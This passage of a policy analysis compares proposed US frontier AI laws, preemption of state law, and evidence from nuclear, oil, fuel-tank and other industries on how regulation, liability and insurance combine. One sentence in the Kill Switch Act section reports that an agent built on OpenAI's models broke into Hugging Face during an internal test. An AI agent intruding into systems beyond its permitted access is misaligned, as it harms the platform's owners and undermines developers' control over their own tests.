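| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | A published safety framework, a yearly audit and registration with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed independent verifier, with a report at least every six months |

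The design combines a compute threshold with the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, but a developer must exceed the compute threshold first, so a company with a small but dangerous biological model would have no duties. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

The licensed verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a weaker test than negligence. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $10 billion and expected catastrophic harm of $1 billion, and a $50 million filter would halve that harm. The model would pass without the filter because its benefits exceed its expected harm. But omitting a $50 million filter that prevents $500 million of expected harm would probably be negligent. A good report from a verifier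 should therefore be weak evidence of reasonable care in a negligence lawsuit, and the bill does not make it a defence.

Under the bill, nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital group that lost only its records could not sue even a verifier that had lied. Without this protection, few firms might accept the work, because one mistake could bankrupt them, and a small verifier could not pay billions anyway. But the bill therefore relies on the government to discipline verifiers. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to be too risky, unless the verifier had recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored.

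The bill gives developers no immunity and creates no new claim against them. Breaking its rules could cost up to $1 million a day for each violation. The bill also requires developers to keep full copies of their audits while they deploy a model and for five years afterwards, so victims might be able to obtain the audits in a lawsuit.

### Who can switch a model off

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would require written findings and could last 90 days, after which it could be renewed. The developer could demand a hearing at which the department would have to justify the order. Defying an order could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

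This would give developers far more protection than Anthropic had in June 2026, but courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end without a judge examining the evidence. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials might still argue that an export control rests on other grounds, such as foreign access.

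Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to go to a judge before suspending a model, and CNA reports that no other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the framework behind the draft covers only developers that build very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

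Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and its developer could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September.

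A statutory duty of care could join the layers more closely than anything in the FRONTIER Act, depending on who can enforce it. If victims could sue for a breach, the duty would guide developers before any harm occurs and determine who pays afterwards. If only the government could enforce it, victims would have to bring an ordinary negligence case and persuade the court to treat the breach as evidence.

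The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown after an incident. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. But that break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill exempts incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others.

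Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act comes closest to a full licensing regime. Every AI company would need a federal charter, and high-risk systems would need approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the proposal is still a framework rather than a bill and does not define "AI company".

The US is developing chip controls separately. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Members of Congress also want to add chip export limits to the annual defence bill. One version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them.

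### Federal bills that act after harm

Trahan has also drafted a liability bill, the CLAIM Act, released on 7 October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) and would let them seek damages (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes it as a way to hold developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Trahan has therefore sponsored both layers in separate bills, so Congress could pass either one without the other.

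The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, is narrower. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that a developer would face civil and criminal liability for failing to install reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The duty does not depend on computing power, so it could apply to a small model that every compute threshold misses. But liability would depend mainly on the developer's knowledge, which could strengthen the incentive Ramakrishnan describes to avoid looking for danger.

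The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would treat AI systems more like ordinary products. Victims could sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn, and in some cases under strict liability. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a business using the system could ask the court to dismiss a claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. Otherwise, the business stays in the case. This gives victims someone else to collect from, but a small clinic could have to pay for a fault in a model it had no way to inspect.

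The following table compares the measures that impose duties before harm.

| Measure and status in December 2026 | What triggers coverage | Who pays after harm | How the layers relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act with the revised Product Liability Directive (adopted, with the directive covering products marketed after 9 December) | 10^25 FLOP or designation for the Act, and any defective product for the directive | The developer, without proof of fault, but only to individuals | Joined where the breached duty is a product safety requirement |
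| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing power | The developer, in a suit by the attorney general or under ordinary tort law | Joined |
| SB 53 (in force) and the RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP, with the main duties depending on revenue | The developer, under ordinary tort law | Side by side |
| FRONTIER Act (in committee) | 10^26 operations, then revenue and spending | The developer, under ordinary tort law, but almost never the verifier | Side by side for developers, traded for verifiers |
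| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill (under negotiation) | The most advanced capabilities | Depends on who can enforce the duty of care | Undecided |

Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### What federal law would override

Many of these bills would also preempt state law, meaning that federal law would override it. Preempting state safety rules removes some duties that apply before harm occurs, while preempting tort claims removes the victim's right to damages. Politicians often discuss the two together, but a developer freed from California's reporting rules could still owe a California hospital $1 billion in damages.

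The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025 threatened both. One clause appeared to protect civil liability, but a Senate Commerce Committee document argued that the clause protected nothing and that AI companies would escape all accountability under state law. That was an opponent's reading, and no court tested it because the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Later proposals have been narrower. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, but not state laws on its use. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the draft would turn the floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". A group of 203 state lawmakers warned that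 the industry would use the provision to challenge state measures in court.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. It would therefore displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, including ordinary negligence law.

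Some lawsuits would still be open to challenge. If the hospitals argued that the developer should have warned the public about a dangerous capability, the developer could reply that a verdict against it would create a new disclosure duty, which the bill forbids. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court treated tort duties as state "requirements" that a federal law on medical devices could override. The hospitals would have a good answer, since the duty to warn is old and applies to every industry. A sentence in the bill expressly preserving tort claims would avoid the argument.

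Trahan has since proposed to override only weaker state laws. She published an outline on 19 November but no bill text, and Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Anthropic's draft would also override some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts. A Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn would replace state AI frameworks but let victims sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* explains. This would give victims across the country a federal claim but remove state rules that might have prevented the injury.

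State laws that join the two layers may be the most exposed to preemption. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave a state free to impose strict liability on frontier developers, because that is not a rule about disclosure, audits or reporting. But a state might make executives personally liable if they had not hired outside evaluators, an idea Ramakrishnan considers. The developer could then argue that the law is in effect an audit requirement. The same argument would apply to a state insurance mandate that required insurers to inspect a developer's safety practices, but Trout's case for such a mandate depends on those inspections.

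## Evidence from industries that already use both

None of the main AI laws requires developers to carry insurance, so evidence on how safety rules, liability and insurance work together has to come from other industries. Nuclear operators, oil producers and fuel stations all face safety rules before an accident and liability after it, and many must also show that they can pay. Researchers can rarely observe one of these layers without the others, so the most useful studies examine cases where a court or legislature changed only one.

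### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

An American company needs either two licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), one to build a reactor and one to run it, or a single combined licence. The NRC then inspects the plant for as long as it operates. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has attached liability and insurance rules to these licences. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that the reactor's owner must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public. After a severe release, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences.

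The act covers theft and sabotage as well as accidents. Kierans and colleagues note that an owner with inadequate security remains liable for what an attacker does, and they see this as a precedent for holding AI developers liable for misuse.

The money comes in layers. These are the sums in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
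|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, in equal shares per reactor | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge, if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two layers | The same owners | 5 per cent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor |
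| Anything above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress decides otherwise | Not specified |

Reactor owners pay a retrospective premium only after an accident whose damage exceeds the primary layer. The owner of an undamaged reactor in Arizona would help pay for such an accident in Pennsylvania. To protect owners' finances, the law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years.

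This arrangement guarantees money for victims but spreads the cost thinly. If one reactor caused $16 billion of damage, its insurer would pay $500 million and the owners would share the remaining $15.5 billion equally. The responsible owner would pay about $163 million for that reactor, or 1 per cent of the damage. It would also lose an expensive power station, which probably gives it a stronger reason to be careful than the payment does.

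No accident has yet caused public damage above the primary layer. The largest set of claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurance adjusters were ready to help by the time the governor recommended evacuating pregnant women and families with young children, and they advanced money for living expenses. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The accident showed that Price-Anderson can pay small claims quickly, but its second layer remains untested.

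Damage from a worse accident could exceed the cap. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be limited to $47.8 billion. Critics call the difference an unjustified subsidy to nuclear power. Supporters answer that victims who relied on ordinary lawsuits might be compensated later or not at all.

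The size rule also leaves a gap for plants made up of small reactors. Reactors below 100 megawatts do not contribute to the second layer, and their owners need at most $74 million of primary insurance. One such policy could cover a whole plant of six 77-megawatt reactors, and the government would pay for further damage up to a total of $560 million, the limit on liability. This 462-megawatt plant would owe no retrospective premiums, while a single 100-megawatt reactor would. A compute threshold that counts each training run separately could leave a similar gap for developers that spread their compute across many smaller runs.

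### What the insurers did and what the regulator did

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of American insurance companies, sells all the primary liability cover. Trout reports that the pool's engineers regularly inspect plants and share their findings and recommendations with the owners. Because there are too few accidents to set premiums from past claims, nuclear insurers also model how an accident might happen.

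Utilities own a second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants themselves. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring this kind of insurance because it doubted that owners could afford the cleanup. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. Nuclear Electric requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the industry inspects itself and shares good practice. INPO once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by taking warnings they had ignored to the company's board and the NRC.

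The insurers therefore added a second set of inspections and a membership rule that gave INPO influence over every owner. The NRC issued the licences, set enforceable safety rules and required owners to insure. INPO's most forceful intervention, a warning to the NRC, also relied on the NRC's power to act on it.

Trout calls the nuclear regime a successful precedent and cites researchers who found INPO very effective. But the record doesn't show how much of the industry's safety came from insurance. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island just as INPO was starting work, and every commercial reactor was subject to both the NRC's rules and INPO's oversight. There were also no uninsured reactors to compare them with.

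Japan's experience also weakens the case for crediting the combination itself. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan licensed reactors, required insurance and placed unlimited liability on operators. But Kierans and colleagues cite research that found a habit of overlooking uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. After the accident, the operator needed financial help from the government to pay the victims.

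In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of US reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes as possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. The NRC says the proposal would remove rigid and unnecessary requirements. New reactors can be brought into the Price-Anderson scheme until the end of 2065, so the insurers may stay in place while the licensing rules loosen. Serious accidents are so rare that the effect of looser rules on safety could take decades to measure.

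### What bonding did to Texas oil producers

Texas offers much better evidence, because it has thousands of producers and changed one rule at a known time. Producers are supposed to plug a well with cement once it stops producing, since an open well can contaminate groundwater. Small companies sometimes went out of business first and left the state to pay for plugging these "orphan wells". Fines did not solve the problem. In 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it imposed, most often because the company had gone bankrupt.

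A law passed in 2001 required every producer to post a bond. Nearly all bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state if the producer left an environmental mess. Unlike an ordinary liability insurer, the bond issuer then tries to recover the money from the producer. A producer that can pay still bears the loss, so a bond creates less moral hazard than insurance.

The bonds were small. A producer with up to ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond. The annual premium was usually 1 to 2.5 per cent of the bond, or $250 to $625. A producer with weak finances or a poor safety record might pay 15 per cent, or $3,750, and have to put up collateral as well.

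Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, followed all 17,672 companies that produced oil or gas in Texas between 1990 and 2010. Each company had to comply with the requirement when it next renewed its annual licence, and renewal dates depended on when the company had first registered, so the timing was close to random. The requirement pushed about 6 per cent of producers out of the market, on top of the roughly 9 per cent that would normally have left that year. The increase was about 12 percentage points among the smallest two-fifths of producers, and there was no effect among the largest fifth.

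The companies that left had broken environmental rules 42 per cent more often per well than those that stayed. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80 per cent cut oil production by about 4 per cent on average. The share of departing companies that left orphan wells fell by about half. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well's pressure, also fell sharply.

The environmental results are less secure than the results on exit because they compare Texas before and after the law, and something else could have changed at the same time. Boomhower found no similar sudden drop in blowouts in neighbouring Louisiana and no other new Texas rule that would explain the improvement. The published version of the study, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), reports that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. According to the American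 Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations of water protection rules fell among small drillers but not among large ones. A general improvement in the industry would probably have affected both.

The bonds improved behaviour but fell far short of covering the damage. The Pulitzer Center (2021) found that they paid for only one-sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015, and Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells. The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) puts the typical cost of plugging a well at $20,000 to $180,000. At the low end, plugging ten wells would cost $200,000, eight times the bond Texas set for them.

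Companies can also sell a liability before it falls due. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. According to the NBER summary, about 8 per cent of wells change hands in a typical year. The least valuable are the most likely to be sold, and they go disproportionately to small companies. Among wells that had stopped producing, sold wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Some of this gap may reflect which wells were sold, not an effort to avoid the cost of plugging them. Small companies can also have lower running costs, which give them a legitimate reason to keep an old well going.

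### Fuel tanks and parent companies

Fuel stations with underground tanks show why the choice of insurer matters. American rules set technical standards for the tanks and require owners to show that they can pay for a leak. Many states let owners meet the second requirement through a public fund, which usually charged careful and careless owners the same amount. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue that private insurance can work where fines and safety mandates do not, because small owners can escape fines through bankruptcy and regulators cannot afford to inspect every station.

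*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), a companion study by Yin, Kunreuther and White, gives the clearest number. It uses 14 years of records from individual stations and Michigan's switch from a state fund to private insurance. Leaks became more than 20 per cent less frequent, which the study equates to over 3,000 avoided leaks in eight years. Its main weakness is its reliance on one state's reform and on reported leaks, since owners who fear a higher premium have a reason not to report them. The study also compares two kinds of cover, so it does not show that insurance is better than none.

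*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) examines the effect of weakening liability. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution. Courts in some parts of the country had been tougher on parents than courts elsewhere, so the ruling affected some subsidiaries more than others. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 per cent compared with the rest, apparently because they invested less in pollution control. Environmental regulation applied throughout, so liability had been adding to its effect. The main weakness of the study is that the plants report their own emissions. It also measures routine pollution, which may respond differently to liability than rare accidents do.

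Boomhower describes a 2002 study by Alberini and Austin with similar results. It found fewer toxic releases in states with strict liability than in states that used negligence, except among the smallest companies. States differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a study of a change in the law. But the exception fits what happened in Texas, where the smallest producers had been the least exposed to liability until they had to post a bond.

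### When regulation is already strong

Liability may add much less to safety in an industry where a regulator tests every product before sale. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009) considers drug makers, which need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and can still be sued. Its evidence comes from a 1988 reform that moved most vaccine injury claims in the United States out of the ordinary courts and into a compensation programme funded by a tax on each dose. Philipson, Sun and Goldman found no sign that vaccines became less safe. If liability raises prices without making a product safer, removing it can leave patients better off.

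Vaccines provide the strongest evidence here that two layers can be redundant, but they are an unusual product. Vaccine makers test on thousands of people before approval, and doctors report suspected injuries afterwards. Serious side effects are also rare, so a small decline in safety would be hard to detect. Patients kept a right to compensation, which a simple grant of immunity would have taken away.

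*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) finds that liability reduced innovation in medical implants. Around 1990, companies that supplied plastics for implants suddenly faced many more lawsuits. Patients sued DuPont, for example, after jaw implants made with its raw material failed and the small company that made them went bankrupt. Large suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers, from whom they had earned very little. Patents for new implants fell by roughly a third compared with patents for other medical devices. Patents are an imperfect measure of useful innovation, and the study does not weigh the lost inventions against injuries that liability may have prevented.

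In aviation, manufacturers' liability affected how owners and pilots behaved. Small aircraft must meet federal safety standards, and pilots need licences. A 1994 law ended most product liability claims against a manufacturer once an aircraft was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) compared accident rates before and after aircraft reached that age. Accidents became less likely once the manufacturer was protected, and owners and pilots appeared to take more care. The study provides little evidence about how liability affects the design of new aircraft, because the manufacturer had built the exempted planes many years earlier.

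France deliberately uses both regulation and liability, so a factory that complies with its environmental permit can still owe damages to its neighbours. In *Liability as a complement to environmental regulation*, Bentata (2014) uses French court cases to argue that liability supplements regulation there instead of duplicating it. This fits Shavell's model, in which liability corrects a standard that is too low for the most dangerous companies. Court decisions show what roles judges give regulation and liability, but they don't show whether factories polluted less as a result. Cases that reach a judgment are also a biased sample of all pollution.

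### What carries over to AI

Most of these industries had accidents that researchers could count and technology that changed slowly. The cost of a leaking tank or an unplugged well also had a practical limit. Frontier AI has few developers, few recorded losses, fast-changing models and failures that can hit thousands of businesses at once. The percentages from Texas or Michigan should not be applied to frontier AI, but some mechanisms behind them do not depend on accident statistics.

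The finding most likely to apply to AI is that companies take less care when someone else's assets are at stake. Akey and Appel observed this in chemical plants and Boomhower in oilfields, but it isn't specific to either industry. A large AI developer could put a risky project into a subsidiary with little money, or license a model to a start-up that would face the lawsuits. Licensing would cost the developer less than a similar transfer would cost an oil company, because the developer keeps the model. A liability rule for AI therefore needs to reach parent companies, and perhaps developers that pass a dangerous model to a company unable to pay damages.

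Screening out weak companies should also work, at least in part. Insurers in Texas could charge a producer more for a bond simply because it had little money. A bond requirement could screen out a poorly funded start-up with a dangerous biological model in the same way, if the law covered such models regardless of training compute. The Texas bonds were far too small, but unlike the undersized mandate in the earlier worked example, they still had an effect because their price depended on the buyer's finances. However, Texas insurers could estimate the cost of plugging a well from its depth, and there is no equivalent measure for a biological model. The largest Texas producers did not react, so the results also give little reason to expect bonds to change the behaviour of Google or Microsoft.

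Accurate pricing probably explains the fall in tank leaks, but in AI it can work only for frequent harms, such as chatbots giving wrong advice. Trout's review of catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, finds that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they recognise but cannot measure precisely, and fail badly with dangers that never occurred to them. New abilities in AI models could easily produce dangers that insurers have not thought of.

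Retrospective premiums look more useful because nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster before setting up the scheme. Ten developers could match the $15 billion nuclear layer by promising $1.5 billion each, and five could do it with $3 billion each. Three billion dollars is under 5 per cent of Anthropic's reported annualised revenue and 60 times Munich Re's limit for AI errors. The full $15 billion would still cover only a small part of a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

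Developers might also be unable to keep these promises after a disaster, when victims would most need the money. Utilities can pay for another company's accident only if their own reactors keep running, and Japan took all of its reactors offline after Fukushima. If an AI disaster came from a weakness that several leading models shared, or led governments to shut those models down, every contributor could lose its income at the same time. A law could require developers to set some of the money aside in advance, though that would make the scheme more expensive.

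Inspection by insurers and peers could also work for AI, but it would be harder to arrange. American utilities mostly served separate areas when they founded INPO, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. They could still lend engineers to a shared insurer, as Trout suggests, following the nuclear industry's example. He also acknowledges that effective private oversight can stop governments from building their own expertise. Private inspectors in nuclear power worked alongside a strong regulator, so their record is poor evidence that insurance can replace one.

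The vaccine study does not support immunity for certified AI developers. Its result depended on extensive tests of a product that stayed the same after approval, whereas AI models keep changing and no developer can test every way criminals will use them. The implant study is more relevant to companies that supply chips or cloud computing. If victims could sue a chip supplier for whatever a small AI customer did, the supplier might stop serving such customers, as the plastics suppliers did. Trout's nuclear-inspired proposal would avoid that problem by concentrating liability on the developer.

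The aviation result applies mainly to businesses and people who choose to use AI. A company that expects the developer to pay for every mistake may check its chatbot's answers less carefully. The hospitals in the earlier example did not choose the model that the criminal used against them. Although they can protect their own networks, they cannot control how the developer trains or releases the model.

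## The objection that two layers cost more than they gain

A government that uses both regulation and liability needs inspectors as well as courts, and developers need compliance staff as well as lawyers. A second layer is worth adding only if the harm it prevents exceeds its added cost. That depends on which layer comes second and how much harm the first fails to prevent.

### The break-even test

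In the worked example based on Shavell's model, if developers have $100 billion of assets, adding liability to a uniform safety standard saves an average of $16.5 million per developer, and adding the standard to liability saves $10.2 million. If they have only $20 billion, adding liability saves nothing, while adding the standard saves $276.2 million.

These savings are net of what developers spend on care, but not of the cost of running either layer. Liability therefore passes the test only if lawyers, courts and insurers add less than $16.5 million per developer. For the standard, inspections and paperwork must add less than $10.2 million plus the legal costs it saves by preventing accidents that would have led to lawsuits.

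Liability could easily cost more than it saves. With both layers in place, the developers in the example would pay an average of $83.3 million in damages. If half of that went to lawyers and other costs, in line with Ball's figure for ordinary American tort cases, legal costs would be $41.7 million, about two and a half times the saving. Legal costs would have to stay below about a fifth of damages for liability to be worth adding. They probably take a smaller share of a $10 billion judgment than of a car accident claim, but there have been no AI judgments of that size to confirm this.

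The answer changes if the regulator overlooks a dangerous developer. The table applies the same assumption about legal costs to the earlier cases, including those where the compute threshold sorted developers well or badly.

| Liability added to (average per developer, $ million) | Saving before legal costs | Legal costs | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uniform standard, assets of $100bn | 16.5 | 41.7 | Loss of 25.2 |
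| A uniform standard, assets of $20bn | 0 | 7.8 | Loss of 7.8 |
| A threshold that sorts developers well, assets of $100bn | 0 | 33.3 | Loss of 33.3 |
| A threshold that sorts developers badly, assets of $100bn | 523.3 | 23.3 | Gain of 500.0 |

A regulator cannot know in advance whether its threshold has sorted developers well. In this example, liability is worth its legal costs if the chance of bad sorting is above about 6 per cent, or about 7 per cent if the overlooked developer has $20 billion of assets. Training compute tracks danger so poorly that the actual chance is probably higher than either figure. But if the overlooked developer has $10 billion or less, liability does not change its behaviour, so the legal costs add no safety at any level of risk.

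The test counts only prevention. Damages move money from a developer to its victims, which is neither a gain nor a loss in the model. A government that values compensation for its own sake could reasonably accept some of the losses in the table.

### What frontier rules cost

Published estimates of what frontier rules cost are too weak to settle whether regulation gains more than it costs. The closest estimate comes from California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which examined a proposed ballot measure to create a commission overseeing certain frontier AI companies. The office expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees, assessments and penalties.

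If the commission cost $30 million a year and oversaw ten developers, each developer's share would be $3 million. If it cost $60 million and oversaw five, the share would be $12 million. If the example's figures are annual, the first share is below the $10.2 million limit and the second is above it. Neither share includes what developers would spend on their own paperwork. The measure could also change where companies invest, but the Legislative Analyst's Office called that effect uncertain.

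Other estimates concern different laws. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the free-market think tank AEI, uses official projections for California's privacy rules, which cover cybersecurity assessments and automated decisions. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* quotes a state analysis of another bill, AB 1018, which would let people appeal automated decisions and could cost agencies across the state government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That figure is a poor guide to what a frontier developer would pay to publish a safety framework or report an incident.

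### Paying twice for the same safety

A developer subject to both layers must satisfy a regulator and may later have to satisfy a jury. Some of this work overlaps, because the test results and logs a regulator requires can also serve as evidence in court. Duplication is more wasteful when several regulators ask for the same information in different formats, but removing liability would not solve that problem.

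It also would not remove the cost of accidents. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that developers typically pass compliance costs on to consumers, but accident costs fall first on victims. A reader replying to an essay in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, similarly argues that a law under which careless developers owe bystanders nothing is a choice to leave the loss with people who could do less to prevent it. The reader would prefer to make lawsuits cheaper, since legal costs also stop injured people from bringing good claims.

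Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (*Connecticut Insurance Law Journal*, 2026) that broad strict liability can also duplicate insurance. Many victims already have health insurance, so they would pay twice for cover against the same injury.

Suppose injuries from a household robot cost each user an average of $10 a year, and nobody can prove that the manufacturers were careless. Strict liability would make manufacturers more careful and reduce the average to $8, so users would gain $2 of safety. Manufacturers would add the $8 they expect to pay in damages to the robot's price. Users would get that $8 back on average, because injured users would receive damages on top of their health insurance. But the price would also cover lawyers and liability insurers. If these cost more than $2 per user, users who were already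 well insured would be worse off. If half of what manufacturers paid went to lawyers and insurers, they would cost $8 per user.

The argument is weaker for people with poor insurance, who gain more from the extra cover. It also depends on the victims being customers. The hospitals in the earlier example did not buy the model the criminal used, so they would receive damages without having paid a higher price for it. In an engineered epidemic, the victims' own insurers might not be able to pay either.

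Another drawback of relying on victims' insurance is that it gives customers no reason to choose safer AI products. Logue notes in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026) that health and disability insurers do not adjust premiums for a customer's exposure to AI products, so a family that buys a dangerous robot pays the same premium as a family that buys a safe one.

Logue would make manufacturers and businesses that use AI pay for all physical injuries arising from it, through a federal scheme like workers' compensation. Officials would award fixed benefits, and victims could no longer sue under state tort law. This could reduce the legal costs that make duplicate insurance expensive. But Logue limits the scheme to risks that insurers can spread across many customers. By that test, the scheme would not suit a failure that injured thousands of people at once.

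### The burden on smaller developers

Fixed costs are hardest on small companies. A $2 million audit would take 4 per cent of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million a year, but about 0.003 per cent of the $65 billion in annualised revenue that Reuters reported for Anthropic.

a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* argues that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development. Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, is a venture-capital firm that invests in start-ups and could profit if they had fewer duties. It says that its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it also has an interest in an AI market that the public trusts.

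The firm considers rules on development an indirect way to prevent harm. To reduce fraud, it would give enforcement agencies more money and staff instead of asking everyone who builds a general-purpose tool to assess how a fraudster might use it. Courts would presume that users were liable for whatever they prompted a model to produce. The victim could overcome this presumption if the developer was clearly responsible, for example because it had designed the product for wrongdoing.

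It would also limit liability. Legislators would consider capping damages and barring claims brought too long after a product's release. Each defendant would pay only for its own share of the fault. Government lawyers, instead of private claimants, might bring cases about AI development. The firm worries that without these limits, only large companies could afford the legal risk, creating what it calls a "liability cartel".

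The main reply to the complaint about compliance costs is that high thresholds already exempt most companies. McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that SB 53 is aimed at frontier models and at developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute. A start-up that adapts another company's model for use by florists would have no duties under either test.

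But these exemptions also cover small models that pose real risks. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* reports that even the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has pointed out this gap. A government can close it by regulating small developers of dangerous models, which makes it harder for them to enter the market, or it can leave those risks to liability law.

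Liability has no such threshold, so a16z's concern about start-ups is stronger here. Many start-ups have no lawyer on staff, and even a weak lawsuit can distract the founders for months. Courts could reduce this burden by dismissing weak claims sooner, without presuming that the user is to blame. That presumption would leave many victims with nobody to sue. The hospitals in the earlier example can't find the criminal, and they would have to overcome the presumption to recover anything from the developer. Since a16z also opposes most rules on development, its proposals would weaken both layers.

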